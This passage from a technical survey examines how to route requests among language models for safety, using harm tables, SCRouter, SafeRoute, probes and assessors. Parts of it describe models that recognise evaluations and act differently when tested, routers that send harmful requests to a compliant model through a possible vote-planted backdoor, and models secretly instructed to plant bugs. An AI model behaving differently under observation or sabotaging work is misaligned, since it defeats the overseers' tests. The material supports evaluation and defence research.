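| Model B | 3% | 92% |
| Model C | 8% | 96% |

A service that looked only at harm would choose A and fail nearly a third of its legitimate users. With a usefulness floor of 90%, the best fixed model is B. A router that could always tell dangerous requests from harmless ones would send the dangerous ones to A and the rest to C. If C does no harm on the harmless requests, the result would be 1% harm and 96% usefulness. Without the floor, the router would have no reason to use C.

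A single average is still a weak safeguard, because a router could answer 90% of harmless requests while refusing every question about medicines, if those made up less than a tenth of harmless traffic. The service can prevent this by setting a minimum answer rate for each important kind of request. It should also define over-refusal before setting any minimum, because the two HELM judges often disagreed about it. Their rankings of models by over-refusal had a correlation of only 0.50, compared with 0.86 for harm, and their top fives shared one model.

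### Whether tested behaviour carries over

A router has to predict what a model will do for users from labels that describe what it did in tests. If models recognise tests and behave differently in them, those predictions can be wrong even when the labels are accurate.

Current models are fairly good at spotting tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These results don't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

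The best evidence of how often models suspect a test comes from developers who can read their models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the safety report that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. When researchers looked at single turns of conversation, they found unspoken awareness alone in 6.5% and spoken awareness in only 1.1%. A router's builder who searches responses for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases. Anthropic says that such awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 is "significant, and not always verbalized".

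Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined reasoning in which a model remarked that it might be in a test. The researchers cut the remark and let the model continue. When the remark had been about a safety test, the model refused 76.3% of the time if it mentioned testing again and 67.2% if it didn't. But a model may be more likely to mention testing when it would refuse the request anyway. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, leaving in a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while leaving in one about an ability test had no significant effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour.

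Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model more careful. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's activations to raise or lower this awareness. In one example, lowering it led the model to carry out a harmful task it had refused, and in another, raising it had the same effect. A model that thinks nothing is real may therefore also do more harm in a test than in use.

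A change of a few points matters to a router mainly when it differs between models, because it can then reverse their ranking, as a judge's unequal misses can. Newer models recognise tests better, so a table could make them look safer than they are relative to older ones, although nobody has yet shown this across a whole pool. A change of 3.9 points is also not small beside the gaps between the safest models, since the lowest harm rate among the 44 models on HELM was 3.3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

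The most practical remedy is to test on real requests. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using challenging requests from its production traffic alongside attacks written by human testers. With users' permission, a service could likewise run a sample of their requests through every model in the pool. It could also use the models' reports on their own conversations, though it would need to check those reports separately. Real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so this works better as a check on the table than as a replacement for it.

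### Labels that go out of date

A company can change the model behind a name after the tests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer names with a version or date, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. The model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation.

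Asking for a dated version helps, but a provider can still change the system prompt or the filters around the model. The same model can also behave differently when another company hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks.

Updates don't reliably make models safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families and found that the attack success rate rose by 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, but fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. For GPT, it rose by 18 points on attacks that combined text and images but fell by 4 on text-only attacks. A router using labels from the older GPT model would therefore underestimate the newer one's risk on requests that combine text and images and overestimate it on text-only requests. It would also keep sending requests to the model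 that used to be safest for them, so an update that weakened that model would affect all of those requests.

The remedy is to keep a fixed set of test requests and run it again regularly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change, the share of those requests on which the outcome differs between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. *D* is more informative for a router than the overall harm rate. If an update fixes 5% of requests and breaks another 5%, the harm rate stays the same but *D* is 10%, and the router's choices may be wrong for all of those requests. *D* doesn't count answers that become more dangerous but are still answers, so a judge still has to mark the new responses for harm.

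Harm marks can change between runs even without an update, because a model's responses vary randomly. If a model has an independent 10% chance of responding harmfully to each request, two runs of the same version will differ in their harm marks on 18% of requests on average (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The service should run the set twice when it first builds the table to measure this variation, because it may lose access to the old version after a silent update. Contract terms can also limit regular testing. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it.

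## Predicting harm from the text of the request

The simplest router learns from the table of harm labels and the words of the requests, and nothing else. It asks the models no test questions, so it adds very little to the cost of an answer or the wait for one. Bhatti and Vaddina built such a router from standard parts for their tests on HELM Safety. It works in three steps:

1. **Turn the request into numbers.** A program lists the words and two-word phrases that appear in at least two requests, leaving out very common words such as "the". It gives each term a weight for each request, which is higher if the term appears often in that request and if few other requests contain it. Researchers call this method TF-IDF. A question about nerve gas gets high weights for "nerve", "gas" and "nerve gas", and zero for nearly every other term.
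2. **Predict each model's chance of harm.** The router has a separate formula for each model, which turns the request's weights into a probability that the model will respond harmfully.
3. **Send the request to the model with the lowest probability.** If the predictions for three models are 30%, 12% and 45%, the second model answers.

The formula in the second step is a logistic regression:

p_i(x) = σ(v_i · z(x) + c_i)

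Here z(x) is the request's list of weights, v_i holds one coefficient per term for model *i*, and c_i is a constant. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A positive coefficient for "nerve gas" raises the model's predicted chance of harm on requests containing that phrase. Training chooses the coefficients that best fit model *i*'s column of the table, with a penalty on large coefficients.

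The third step is difficult because every prediction contains some error. The router picks the model with the lowest predicted risk, so it tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. A larger pool of models makes this worse because more predictions can turn out too low. The safest models are also the hardest to learn about because they have produced so few harmful responses. The safest of HELM's 44 models has only 13 on record, which leaves about ten for fitting its formula after researchers set some requests aside for testing.

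The router also reads each request without the earlier messages in the conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) reports that all the earlier routers it surveys do the same. A follow-up such as "How much would an adult need?" contains no dangerous word, and its text doesn't show whether the subject is a vitamin or a poison.

### Other kinds of selector

Fitting one regression per model is one way to build a selector. It suits a pool that changes often, because adding a model requires only one new formula. However, the router then compares probabilities from separately fitted formulas, so if one formula consistently underestimates the probability of harm, its model gets too many requests.

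Lindauer and colleagues describe several alternatives from research on solvers. One is pairwise comparison, in which a separate program for each pair of models predicts which will do better, and the request goes to the model with the most predicted wins. This method learns the difference between models directly, which is what a router needs. But if the labels are simply "harmful" or "harmless", it can learn which of two models is safer only from requests on which exactly one of them fails. It also needs a program for every pair, which means 946 programs for a pool of 44 models. Pairwise comparison therefore suits a small pool of models that often fail on different requests.

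Clustering sorts past requests into groups of similar ones and records the safest model for each group. A new request goes to the model recorded for the nearest group. Each choice is based on many past results, so clustering works well when the models' weaknesses follow broad topics, but it misses differences within a group. Lindauer and colleagues also describe stacking, in which another program chooses a model using the predictions of several selectors.

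Routers for language models often use nearest neighbours instead. The router finds, say, the 20 past requests most similar to the new one and counts each model's failures on them. If model A failed on four and model B on one, it sends the request to B. The method needs no training, and each new record takes effect immediately, so it suits a service with a large log of similar requests. But the router will find 20 neighbours even for a very unusual request, and they may have nothing useful in common with it.

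A shared ability model uses a method from educational testing. Each model gets a short list of ability numbers, A_m, and a program turns each request into a matching list of demands, u(x). The predicted chance of a good response is σ(u(x) · A_m + c_m). Results from every model help train that program, so this approach suits a large pool of models with few records each. One ability number per model is not enough, because if more ability always helps, the same model is the best choice for every request.

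The choice of family may matter less than this variety suggests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of routers on 15 data sets, using a pool of 20 small models. The leading routers scored about the same, including Avengers, which relies mainly on clustering and trains no neural network. They also scored close to a simple rule that sent every question in a data set to the model with the best record on that data set. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that routers mostly learn to tell broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and programming.

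The routers did poorly on the questions where the choice of model mattered most. On 410 of the test questions, at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, and Avengers picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. A random pick would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the router's picks reflected some information about individual questions, but not much.

### How well text predicts harm on HELM Safety

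Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well several kinds of request features predict harm, using the same 393 HELM requests. They divided the seven request categories into five sets, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 44 models. The encoders are neural networks that turn text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

| Features | AUROC on held-out categories |
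|---|---|
| Length of the request only | 0.5264 |
| MiniLM, an encoder with 22 million parameters | 0.6060 |
| Words and phrases (TF-IDF) | 0.6509 |
| Qwen3 encoder, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6565 |
| Qwen3 encoder, 4 billion parameters | 0.6831 |
| Qwen3 encoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.6901 |

The text of a request contains some warning of harm. When Bhatti and Vaddina shuffled the labels so there was nothing to learn, the score fell to 0.5049. But even the largest encoder ranks a harmful case above a harmless one only 69% of the time. A smaller encoder that they retrained on the harm labels reached 0.6674.

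The score from words and phrases varies widely between models, falling between 0.50 and 0.80 for most of the 44. For 12 of them, the length of the request predicts harm better than its words do. A router that compares predictions across these models is therefore comparing some informed estimates with others that are little better than random guesses.

Even a large encoder adds little cost. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that the largest one adds about 1.2% to the price of a 300-token answer from the cheapest model in their pool (a token is a word or part of a word). Whether a score of 0.69 is enough to beat the best fixed model depends on the pool of models and on how the evaluator picks that fixed model.

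An AUROC for each model also doesn't measure how well a program can choose between models. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 5% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and model B to 10% and 60%. A program that can only tell hard requests from easy ones will predict both models' failures fairly well. But A is safer on both kinds of request, so the program gives a router no reason to use B.

Something like this may be happening on HELM. Bhatti and Vaddina trained one program to predict from the text how hard a request is for models in general, judging by the other models' results. It scored 0.6505, almost exactly as well as the word-based formulas fitted to each model separately. The two tests used different features, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that for new kinds of request, the text is mostly useful for predicting which requests are dangerous for every model, and is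 little help in predicting which model would handle them best.

### What the router learns about categories

The scores rise sharply when the test requests resemble the training requests. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the word-and-phrase test with the 393 requests split at random, so that the training set contained examples from the same categories as the test set. The AUROC rose from 0.6509 to 0.8561, although the features and training method were the same. The program had drawn its word list from all the requests, including the test ones. This small flaw doesn't explain the rise, because a list drawn from the training requests alone gave nearly the same scores, 0.6418 and 0.8549.

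Bhatti and Vaddina's explanation is that the router learns to recognise the category of each request. This alone can produce a fairly high AUROC. If two categories, X and Y, are equally common, and a model responds harmfully to 60% of X requests and 10% of Y requests, a program that gives every X request the same high score and every Y request the same low one would have an AUROC of about 0.77. On a test containing only X requests, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because it can't distinguish between requests in the same category.

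The held-out test is close to that second case. The seven categories are split across five test sets, so at least three sets contain only one category. The score for those sets depends entirely on distinguishing requests of the same kind, which is harder than distinguishing fraud from chemistry. So the score probably drops from 0.86 to 0.65 partly because the test is harder, and only the rest of the drop occurs because the category is new to the router.

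Recognising categories is useful when a service receives the same kinds of dangerous request month after month, because the router can learn which model is weak on each kind. The higher score is a fair guide for such a service as long as its traffic stays the same, but a poor guide to how the router will handle a new kind of misuse, which a service can't rule out in advance. The safest course is to report both scores and to expect something close to the lower one for any request that looks unlike the training data.

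### How SCRouter weighs usefulness against security

The basic router predicts only harm, not usefulness. Zhang and colleagues designed SCRouter for a mixture of ordinary requests and "security requests", which are harmful or contain malicious instructions. They use *utility* to mean responding to ordinary requests correctly and usefully, and *security* to mean refusing harmful requests or resisting malicious instructions.

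SCRouter also chooses how long the response may be. It picks from 12 models and 12 token budgets, which makes 144 options for each request. Eleven of the budgets run from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and the twelfth gives the model no instruction about length. SCRouterBench, the data set behind Zhang and colleagues' rankings of the 12 models, records how every option performed on each request.

Length matters because a safe response is often a short refusal. Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility, for example, rose from 10.4% at the smallest budget to 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens, but its security was highest at 120 tokens, where its utility was 40.5%.

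The router begins with an encoder, which turns request *x* into a list of numbers z(x). A small program called a probe then calculates the *security weight*:

w(x) = σ(v · z(x) + v₀)

This formula is the same type as the basic router's, but Zhang and colleagues trained it on requests they had labelled 0 for ordinary and 1 for security. Its output, w(x), is therefore the estimated probability that a request belongs to the security group. w(x) doesn't measure how dangerous the request is or which model would fail on it.

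The router then considers each option *a*, a combination of a model *m* and a budget *b*. It estimates the number of tokens that the model needs to finish its answer, B*, and treats the logarithm of that number as normally distributed with mean λ and spread s. The probability that the answer fits within the budget is:

π(x, a) = Φ((log b − λ)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each goal *t*, either utility or security, the predicted quality is an average over answers that finish and answers that the limit cuts off:

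Q_t = πF_t + (1 − π)T_t

F_t is the predicted quality of a finished answer, and T_t is the predicted quality of an unfinished one. They have to be separate because an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem is usually worthless, but an unfinished response to a harmful request is often still safe. Both predictions come from shared ability models. Zhang and colleagues trained the utility model only on ordinary requests and the security model only on security requests, so no request needed both kinds of score.

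Finally, SCRouter combines the two predictions and subtracts a charge for cost:

Q(x, a) = (1 − w)Q_U + wQ_S

chosen option = the one with the highest (1 − μ)Q(x, a) − μC(x, a)

C is the expected price of the answer as a fraction of a fixed reference price. The operator sets μ between 0 and 1 to say how much cost matters.

Here is how the rule works for two options, with invented figures.

| | Option A | Option B |
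|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Predicted security | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Combined quality if w = 0.1 | 0.870 | 0.635 |
| Combined quality if w = 0.9 | 0.630 | 0.915 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If cost doesn't matter (μ = 0), the router sends requests that look ordinary to A and requests that look dangerous to B, switching when the probe's weight w reaches about 0.46. If the probe gives a dangerous request a weight of 0.2, the router sends it to A, however accurate the security predictions are.

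Cost can have the same effect. Once μ is above about 0.42, even the request with a security weight of 0.9 goes to A, because A is much cheaper. The rule has no upper limit on harm, so an operator who raises μ to save money may also accept more harmful responses. A service could prevent this by ruling out every option whose predicted security is too low before comparing prices.

The separate training sets also have a drawback, because SCRouterBench scores security requests only for security and ordinary requests only for utility. Its six sources of ordinary requests include tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, but no test of over-refusal such as XSTest. So the benchmark would not show whether SCRouter sends a pharmacist's question to a model that refuses it.

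### What SCRouter's scores show

Zhang and colleagues score routers from 0 (random choice) to 100 (perfect choice), averaging over a range of costs. They tested each router on new requests from the training sources and on 2,753 requests from nine sources not used in training. The table gives scores for security requests only. SCRouter-L is the version with the largest encoder, and the other routers are earlier designs retrained on the same data.

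| Router | Method | Familiar sources | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | Separate ability models for utility and security | 72.0 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | One neural network per option | 39.1 | 0.3 |
| CARROT-KNN | Nearest neighbours | 38.8 | 1.2 |
| CARROT-Linear | Linear model | 30.4 | −9.1 |
| RADAR (linear rule) | A single ability scale | 27.4 | 19.9 |
| NIRT | Shared ability model with a neural network | 17.1 | −14.3 |

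On security requests from unseen sources, two of these earlier routers do little better than random choice, and two do worse. R2-Router and the nearest-neighbour router lose nearly all of their advantage. RADAR keeps most of its smaller advantage, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its simple model has less capacity to overfit the training sources. But NIRT also uses abilities and does worse than random choice, so the choice of family doesn't protect a router from new kinds of request.

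The comparison somewhat favours SCRouter. The CARROT routers and NIRT choose only a model and leave the length at its default, so they can't use short, cheap refusals. At costs below their minimum, the scoring gives them the same result as random choice. This can't explain the whole gap, since R2-Router has all 144 options and does no better on familiar security requests than the nearest-neighbour router, which has 12.

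Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of SCRouter-L one at a time. These scores cover ordinary and security requests together.

| Version | Familiar sources | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full router | 60.9 | 48.1 |
| One quality model for both goals | 49.9 | 37.3 |
| Same security weight for every request | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| No separation of finished and cut-off answers | 55.0 | 42.4 |
| Simpler treatment of budgets | 58.3 | 43.0 |

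Predicting utility and security separately matters most to the router's performance. Without separate predictions, it scores little more than R2-Router's 48.0 on familiar sources. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single model tends to fit the more common utility labels and predicts security less well. A safety router that learns from one overall quality score is likely to have the same problem.

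Much of the loss on unfamiliar sources comes from the probe. It identifies 99.6% of familiar security requests but only 74.2% of unfamiliar ones, so SCRouter treats about a quarter of the unfamiliar dangerous requests largely as ordinary questions. The probe also misidentifies 13.3% of unfamiliar ordinary requests as security requests. This error would matter more in real use, where dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 unfamiliar requests were dangerous, the probe would catch about seven and misidentify about 130 harmless ones.

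A larger encoder doesn't clearly help with new requests. SCRouter-L has the best security score on familiar sources, but SCRouter-M, with a much smaller encoder, does slightly better on unseen ones, at 49.8. Zhang and colleagues also held out each of the 15 training sources in turn, and the version with the smallest encoder had the best average. Li and colleagues found that the choice of encoder made little difference to accuracy. On HELM, however, the largest encoder predicted harm best in held-out categories. A service would have to test several encoders on its own held-out requests.

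The scale doesn't show whether a router is safer than the best fixed model, which is the most important comparison because that model is the service's real alternative. A score of 72 means only that the router covered 72% of the distance from random choice to perfect choice. Suppose that at some price a random choice is secure 60% of the time, a perfect choice 100% and the best fixed model 90%. A router that scores 72 is then secure 88.8% of the time, which is worse than the fixed model. The same router would score 1.12 on Lindauer and colleagues' scale, where 1 means no better than the best single solver and higher scores are worse.

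Zhang and colleagues don't give the best fixed option's score on their scale, so their results show that SCRouter beats other routers but not whether it beats a single well-chosen model. They also don't test the simplest use of the probe, sending likely security requests to Foundation-Sec-8B, the top model for security, and everything else to the model with the best utility. Without that test, we can't tell how much the 144 separate predictions add.

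### Where general-purpose routers send harmful requests

Many routers learn from people's preferences between two answers, without any safety labels. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three from RouteLLM, an open-source project. Each router predicts whether a strong, expensive model would answer better than a weak, cheap one. The routers were trained on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and 120,000 further samples that included GPT-4's judgements.

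One of them uses a shared ability model. It gives each model a score for the request, δ(M, q), and calculates the strong model's chance of winning as:

P(strong wins) = σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q))

Nothing in this formula represents harm, so safety can affect the choice only through the votes.

Kassem and colleagues gave the routers 50 plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mistral-7B. They also tested two routers that Amazon sells through its Bedrock service, each of which chooses between a larger and a smaller model from the same company.

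| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Shared ability model (matrix factorisation) | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 8% |
| Llama-3 8B classifier | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |

The first two routers do much worse than choosing a model at random. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request in these tests, while GPT-4o refused all of them when they were not disguised. The ability-model router would therefore produce harmful responses to about 96% of these requests, compared with 50% for random choice and none for a service that always used GPT-4o. When the researchers rewrote the requests with persuasive arguments, GPT-4o complied with 60%, so always using the stronger model would not prevent all harmful responses.

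The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the Bedrock models complied with harmful requests. Sending such a request to the smaller model is a mistake only if that model is less safe. The models, which include Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. The figures still show that two routers from one vendor can treat the same requests very differently.

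These routers seem to respond more to the subject of a request than to its difficulty. The ability-model router sent even the simplest sums and programming tasks to GPT-4o. Adding mathematical or programming keywords to other requests changed its choice 98% of the time. Harmful requests look like ordinary prose, and the router tends to send ordinary prose to the cheap model.

Kassem and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples. They see this as a possible backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone could plant through the votes. The weakness could also arise without tampering, since a voter who asks for something harmful may prefer the model that helps to the one that refuses, and a router trained on such votes would learn to favour the less safe model. In either case, a service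 that already routes for cost should check where its harmful requests go, even if it has no plans to route for safety.

### SafeRoute chooses between two detectors

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), another well-known router, chooses between a small and a large guard model. Guard models read a request or a response and flag it if it is harmful. A large guard is usually more accurate than a small one but takes longer to run. SafeRoute does not choose which model answers the user.

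The training label for each example is 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. The router predicts the probability that the label is 1, and calls the large guard only when that probability is above one half. This is a sensible target for any router whose default model takes less compute, because it marks only the cases where switching helps. A router that chooses which model answers a request could use a similar label, which would be 1 if the default model's response is harmful and the other model's is not.

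On one test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful cases a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect switch between them would score 0.81 and use the large guard for 5.3% of cases. SafeRoute scored 0.73, closing about a fifth of the gap between the large guard and the perfect switch. Averaged over six test sets, SafeRoute was about as accurate as the large guard alone and used the large guard for roughly 20% of cases.

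Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a switching error can cost:

R_router ≤ R_perfect + M√P(wrong choice)

R is the average prediction loss, and M measures the typical size of the difference between the two guards' losses. Because of the square root, a router that makes the wrong choice 4% of the time can lose up to 0.2M. The limit shrinks as the router improves, but a service's operators can use it only if they know the error rate on their own traffic. That rate may rise when new kinds of request appear.

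SafeRoute relies on access to the inside of a model. Its input is the small guard's internal state, taken from the last layer after the guard has read the final token. The service can read this state because it runs the guard itself, but it couldn't do so for an answering model behind a closed interface. When Lee and colleagues replaced the internal state with features from ModernBERT, a separate encoder that reads only the text, the router overfitted severely. They suggest that an outside encoder can't capture what the small guard doesn't know.

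## Testing the models from outside, and what their self-reports are worth

SATzilla, the program that chooses among solvers for logical formulas, counts a formula's variables and clauses and also runs simple solvers on it for a short time. It records, for example, how many steps a solver takes to reach its best attempt and how many clauses that attempt leaves unsatisfied. It uses these numbers, along with its other features, to predict how long each full solver would take. Two formulas of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty, and a short run can reveal differences that the counts miss.

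Trials take time, so they are worth skipping when they aren't needed. Kerschke and colleagues describe a "pre-solving" phase in the best selectors, which first run a fixed sequence of solvers for a short time each. This solves the easy formulas, and the selector computes features only for the rest.

A router can test language models in a similar way, but it learns less from each trial. If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them, and the problem is solved. A model's trial answer needs a judge, and an answer that starts harmlessly may become harmful later.

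### Five ways to probe a language model

The table describes five probes. The numbers of tokens, samples and rewordings are examples, and a service could choose others.

| Probe | What the service runs | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial answer | The request, stopping each model after 30 tokens | Probability, according to a judge, that the model is complying | One reading and 30 tokens per model, plus judging |
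| Repeated sampling | The same request ten times | Share of answers that are harmful | Ten answers per model, plus judging |
| Rewording | Five versions of the request with the same meaning | Share of versions that get the same outcome, such as a refusal | Five answers per model, plus writing the versions |
| Follow-up questions | One answer, then about 50 fixed yes-or-no questions about it | 50 probabilities of "yes" | One answer per model and 50 short replies |
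| Another model's verdict | A different model reads the request or a trial answer | Probability that it is harmful | One reading and a one-word reply |

Short trial answers are probably the most efficient way to check for harm, because a refusal usually shows in the first sentence. A 30-token trial from each of three models adds 90 tokens. If the chosen model can continue from its own trial, only the other two trials are wasted, which is 60 tokens, or 20% of a normal 300-token answer. The trial will miss a model that opens with a warning and then gives the dangerous details.

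Sampling a model repeatedly on the same request estimates its risk on that request and can separate a stable weakness from bad luck. But detecting a small risk takes many samples. If a model has a 10% chance of responding harmfully, ten samples will all be harmless about 35% of the time.

Rewording a request tests how consistently a model responds, but a consistent model can still be unsafe. If a model refuses one of five versions and answers the other four, its refusal is fragile. A model that complies with all five versions of a harmful request gets a perfect agreement score, so the router also has to judge the safety of at least one answer.

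Another model's verdict on whether a request is harmful can show that the request needs care, but the router can't use it to choose between models, since it is the same whichever model answers. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* found that asking general-purpose models whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised detectors on the market. Some of those detectors caught almost none of the harmful questions that users asked directly.

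### When a probe repays its cost

A probe is only useful when it changes the router's choice. Let *s* be the share of requests on which it does so, and *d* the average fall in the chance of harm on those requests. If the service would pay *L* to prevent one harmful response, and the probe costs *c* per request, the probe is worth running when:

c < L × s × d

Suppose a probe changes the choice of model on 2% of requests and lowers the chance of harm on those requests from 30% to 10%. It prevents four harmful responses per 1,000 requests. If probing 1,000 requests costs $1, the service pays 25 cents for each harmful response prevented. If the probe often moves requests to a worse model, *d* can be negative, and then the probe isn't worth running even if it's free.

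The product s × d can't exceed the headroom, so even a perfect probe would prevent at most 33 harmful responses per 1,000 HarmBench requests for a service that already uses the safest of HELM's 44 models. Such requests are rare in ordinary traffic. If they make up one in 1,000, the service would have to probe about 30,000 requests to prevent one harmful response.

The remedy is to probe only suspicious requests. If a low-compute text filter flags 1% of the traffic, and that 1% includes 90% of the dangerous requests, the number of probes per harmful response prevented falls from about 30,000 to about 340.

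Developers already reduce the cost of outside checks in this way. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. It more than halved human testers' successful attempts to get round the safeguards, but raised computing costs by 50%. Anthropic therefore put a lighter classifier in front of it, which screens every exchange and passes on only those it flags. The lighter classifier can be allowed more false alarms because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

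### Predicting success from follow-up questions

Follow-up questions have the most detailed evidence of the five probes, but it concerns correctness rather than harm. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer a question and then asked it about 50 more. These included "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For each follow-up, the researchers recorded the probability that the model's next word would be "yes":

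z_j = P(yes | request, answer, follow-up question j)

A linear formula then predicted from these probabilities whether the original answer was correct. Training sets the weight of each question, so the method doesn't assume that the model's replies are true. If a model agrees that its answers are free from bias more often when it is wrong, that question gets a negative weight, and a "yes" lowers the predicted chance that the original answer was correct.

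The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of two simpler ones. The first is to ask the model one question about its confidence after it has answered. The second, semantic entropy, is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

| Task | Model | One confidence question | Semantic entropy | About 50 follow-ups |
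|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming contests | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming contests | GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

On these tasks the models' stated confidence is close to useless, but a trained formula that combines many of their replies is somewhat useful. The difference is smaller on factual questions. When Sam and colleagues trained the formula on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, it scored 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the single confidence question.

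These transfer tests are encouraging for a router that has no access to its models' internals. A predictor that used the model's internal state did no better than guessing on the same two tests (0.49 and 0.50). The follow-up formula also carried over from smaller to larger models of the same family, with scores of 0.84 and 0.83. But all the models are several generations old, and new kinds of factual question are a smaller change than new kinds of misuse.

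Sam and colleagues came closest to testing safety with tampered models. They secretly instructed GPT models to give wrong answers or to plant bugs in code, and trained a classifier to tell these from the normal versions. The classifier was right 87% to 93% of the time on factual questions and at least 99% of the time on code. It detects the kinds of malicious instruction it was trained on, but it doesn't predict whether an untampered model will give a harmful answer.

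The same replies could also be used to identify, almost perfectly, which size of model had produced them. A service could therefore use follow-up questions to detect when a provider replaces the model behind a name without announcing it, which is one reason harm labels go out of date.

Some providers don't reveal the probability of "yes". The service then has to ask each question *k* times and count. Sam and colleagues prove that, with *n* training examples, the error this causes in the formula shrinks in proportion to:

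1/√n + √n/k

The second term vanishes only if *k* grows faster than the square root of *n*, so a larger training set requires more samples of every reply. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, sampling lowered the AUROC by less than two points. Asking more questions also helped, with diminishing returns.

The main drawback for a router is that it can question a model only after the model has answered, so comparing three models means paying for three complete answers. It is cheaper to let a default model answer, question it about that answer, and ask a fallback model only if the predicted risk is high. The user then has to wait for the questioning, although the service can ask all the questions at once.

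### Assessors that learn from past results

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an *assessor* as an external model that predicts how another system will perform on a particular task from features of that task. Making the prediction doesn't require running the other system. One of the paper's assessors combines many decision trees to predict success from 18 ratings of what the task demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Another is an 8-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained on the text of the tasks.

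*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a public test for pairs of models and assessors. Its researchers trained assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on the rest and on a separate set of reasoning tasks. They also trained small language models as assessors, but these performed worse than the other kinds. Both papers tested correctness, not harm. Bhatti and Vaddina did the equivalent for harm with formulas fitted to the words of each request, which lost much of their accuracy on held-out categories.

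An ordinary assessor needs a long record for every model, which is a problem when a service adds a new model. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) presents a method that needs less data from each new model, also tested on correctness. The researchers choose a small set of reference questions that many older models have already answered. They train one assessor on the features of each question and each model's pattern of successes on the reference set. A new model only has to answer the reference questions before the assessor can predict its results on other questions.

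To estimate harm, the service would have to choose the reference requests carefully. A model with a 1% harm rate would have no failures on 100 typical requests about 37% of the time, and its record would then look the same as a perfect model's. Requests on which the existing models' results differ would be more informative. The method also depends on the new model resembling the older ones, so it could miss a weakness that none of them had.

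Correctness may also be easier to predict than harm. A model generally gives a wrong answer because it couldn't produce the right one, so signs of uncertainty help predict errors. But a model can be both confident and competent when it gives a harmful answer. A router's builder can use these methods, but can't assume they will predict harm as well as they predict correctness.

### What other models' failures reveal

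One strong predictor of harm that doesn't depend on the text is how many of the other models responded harmfully to the same request. On HELM, Bhatti and Vaddina put its AUROC at 0.7993, compared with 0.6901 for the best text feature on held-out categories. When they tried to predict this count from text, they recovered only about half of its advantage over guessing.

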